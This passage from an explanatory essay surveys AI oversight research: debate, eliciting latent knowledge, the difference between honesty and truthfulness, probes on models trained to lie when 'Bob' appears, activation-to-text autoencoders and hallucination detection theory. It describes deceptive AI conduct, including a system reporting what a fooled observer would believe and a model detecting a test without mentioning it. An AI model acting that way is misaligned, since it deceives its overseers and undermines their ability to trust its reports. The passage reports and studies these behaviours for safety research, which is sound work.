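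In these studies the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and they could prove some of it with quotations. Judges who lack skill may be harder to help. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones. Debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where both sides had the same information. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that the judge's biases can also undermine debate. Researchers can only score a debate if they already know the right answer, so all these results come from questions that somebody could check.

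Debate also can't replace missing evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

### What a system has worked out and what it reports

A system may work out the right answer and still give a different one. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting it to report the answer it worked out "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owners watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI might have the information to predict the theft, but the owners would still see a diamond.

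The owners could train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding right answers in cases where they know what happened. Two ways of answering would do equally well in this training. The AI could report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could report what it predicts a person watching the camera would believe. These answers differ only when the person would be wrong, as with the photograph, and the owners can't label such cases correctly because they are fooled too. Preferring the simpler method doesn't solve the problem, because predicting a person's beliefs might well be simpler.

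A system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it has worked out, whether or not that is true. Doctors who told ulcer patients that stress had made them ill were honest but wrong. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), a prisoner says something dishonest but true when he tries to mislead his captors by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade has moved there, and they find him.

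Looking inside a system can therefore show at most whether it is honest. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues tested whether this works by training language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a simple classifier to find the right answers from the models' internal activity. Trained on easy questions and tested on harder ones, it recovered about three-quarters of the ability to tell true from false that the models' own answers had lost. That is encouraging, because people would have to train such a tool on questions they can answer and use it on ones they can't. But the researchers had trained the models to be dishonest and knew what they were looking for.

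Newer tools turn a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each step, into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe these numbers in words and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The pair scores better when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

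No person has to approve the descriptions, so this training doesn't directly reward telling people what they already believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly reward accuracy either. A description could include a false detail without spoiling the reconstruction. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used other methods to confirm important findings. In some tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had detected a test, although its output didn't mention one. This is another reason to be cautious about track records, because a model that detects a test might behave differently in ordinary use.

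The need for tools that interpret a model's internal activity is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves people less to read. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a complete account of how models work, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 he described a shift towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Turning internal activity into text is one of the more promising approaches, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

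### Can a detector learn to spot falsehoods?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program trained only on true statements usually cannot determine whether a language model ever produces false ones, even with a large collection of examples and unlimited computing power.

The setup starts with a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, called a "language". The detector is given the list but not told which world is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce a given statement. After each example, it guesses whether everything the model can produce is true. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, even if it can never confirm that it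 has reached that point.

For example, suppose the houses on a street are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, either up to some last number or forever. A model's output includes a house at every number, which is a hallucination unless the street is endless. The detector is given only examples of houses that exist. If it gets 1, 2, 3 and so on without a break, it must at some point guess that the model is right, or it would fail on the endless street. Suppose it does so after house 500. If the examples then repeat earlier houses, it must eventually change its guess, because the street may end at 500. House 501 can then appear, followed by more new houses until the detector changes its guess back. Whatever method the detector uses, someone can choose an order of examples that keeps its guess changing forever.

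Karbasi and colleagues show that detection is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the real world from true statements alone. Results by E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 imply that this is impossible for most collections of worlds, but it is possible for some. For example, if the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, a detector could keep track of the largest number that divides every example so far, which would eventually be the unknown number. Karbasi and colleagues, however, say that no detector exists for this example.

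Detection becomes possible for any list of worlds if the examples include false statements labelled as false, and every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label. The detector looks for a statement labelled false that the model would produce. If it finds one, it reports that the model hallucinates, and until then it reports that the model doesn't. On a street with 500 houses, an example saying there is no house at 501 is enough to detect a model that would claim there is one.

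Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training models on feedback from experts who mark errors. The theorem doesn't limit how long detection may take, though, and even if a detector has found no error so far, the next label might reveal one. The labels also have to come from someone who already knows the answers. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, and whether detection would still be possible if some labels were wrong.
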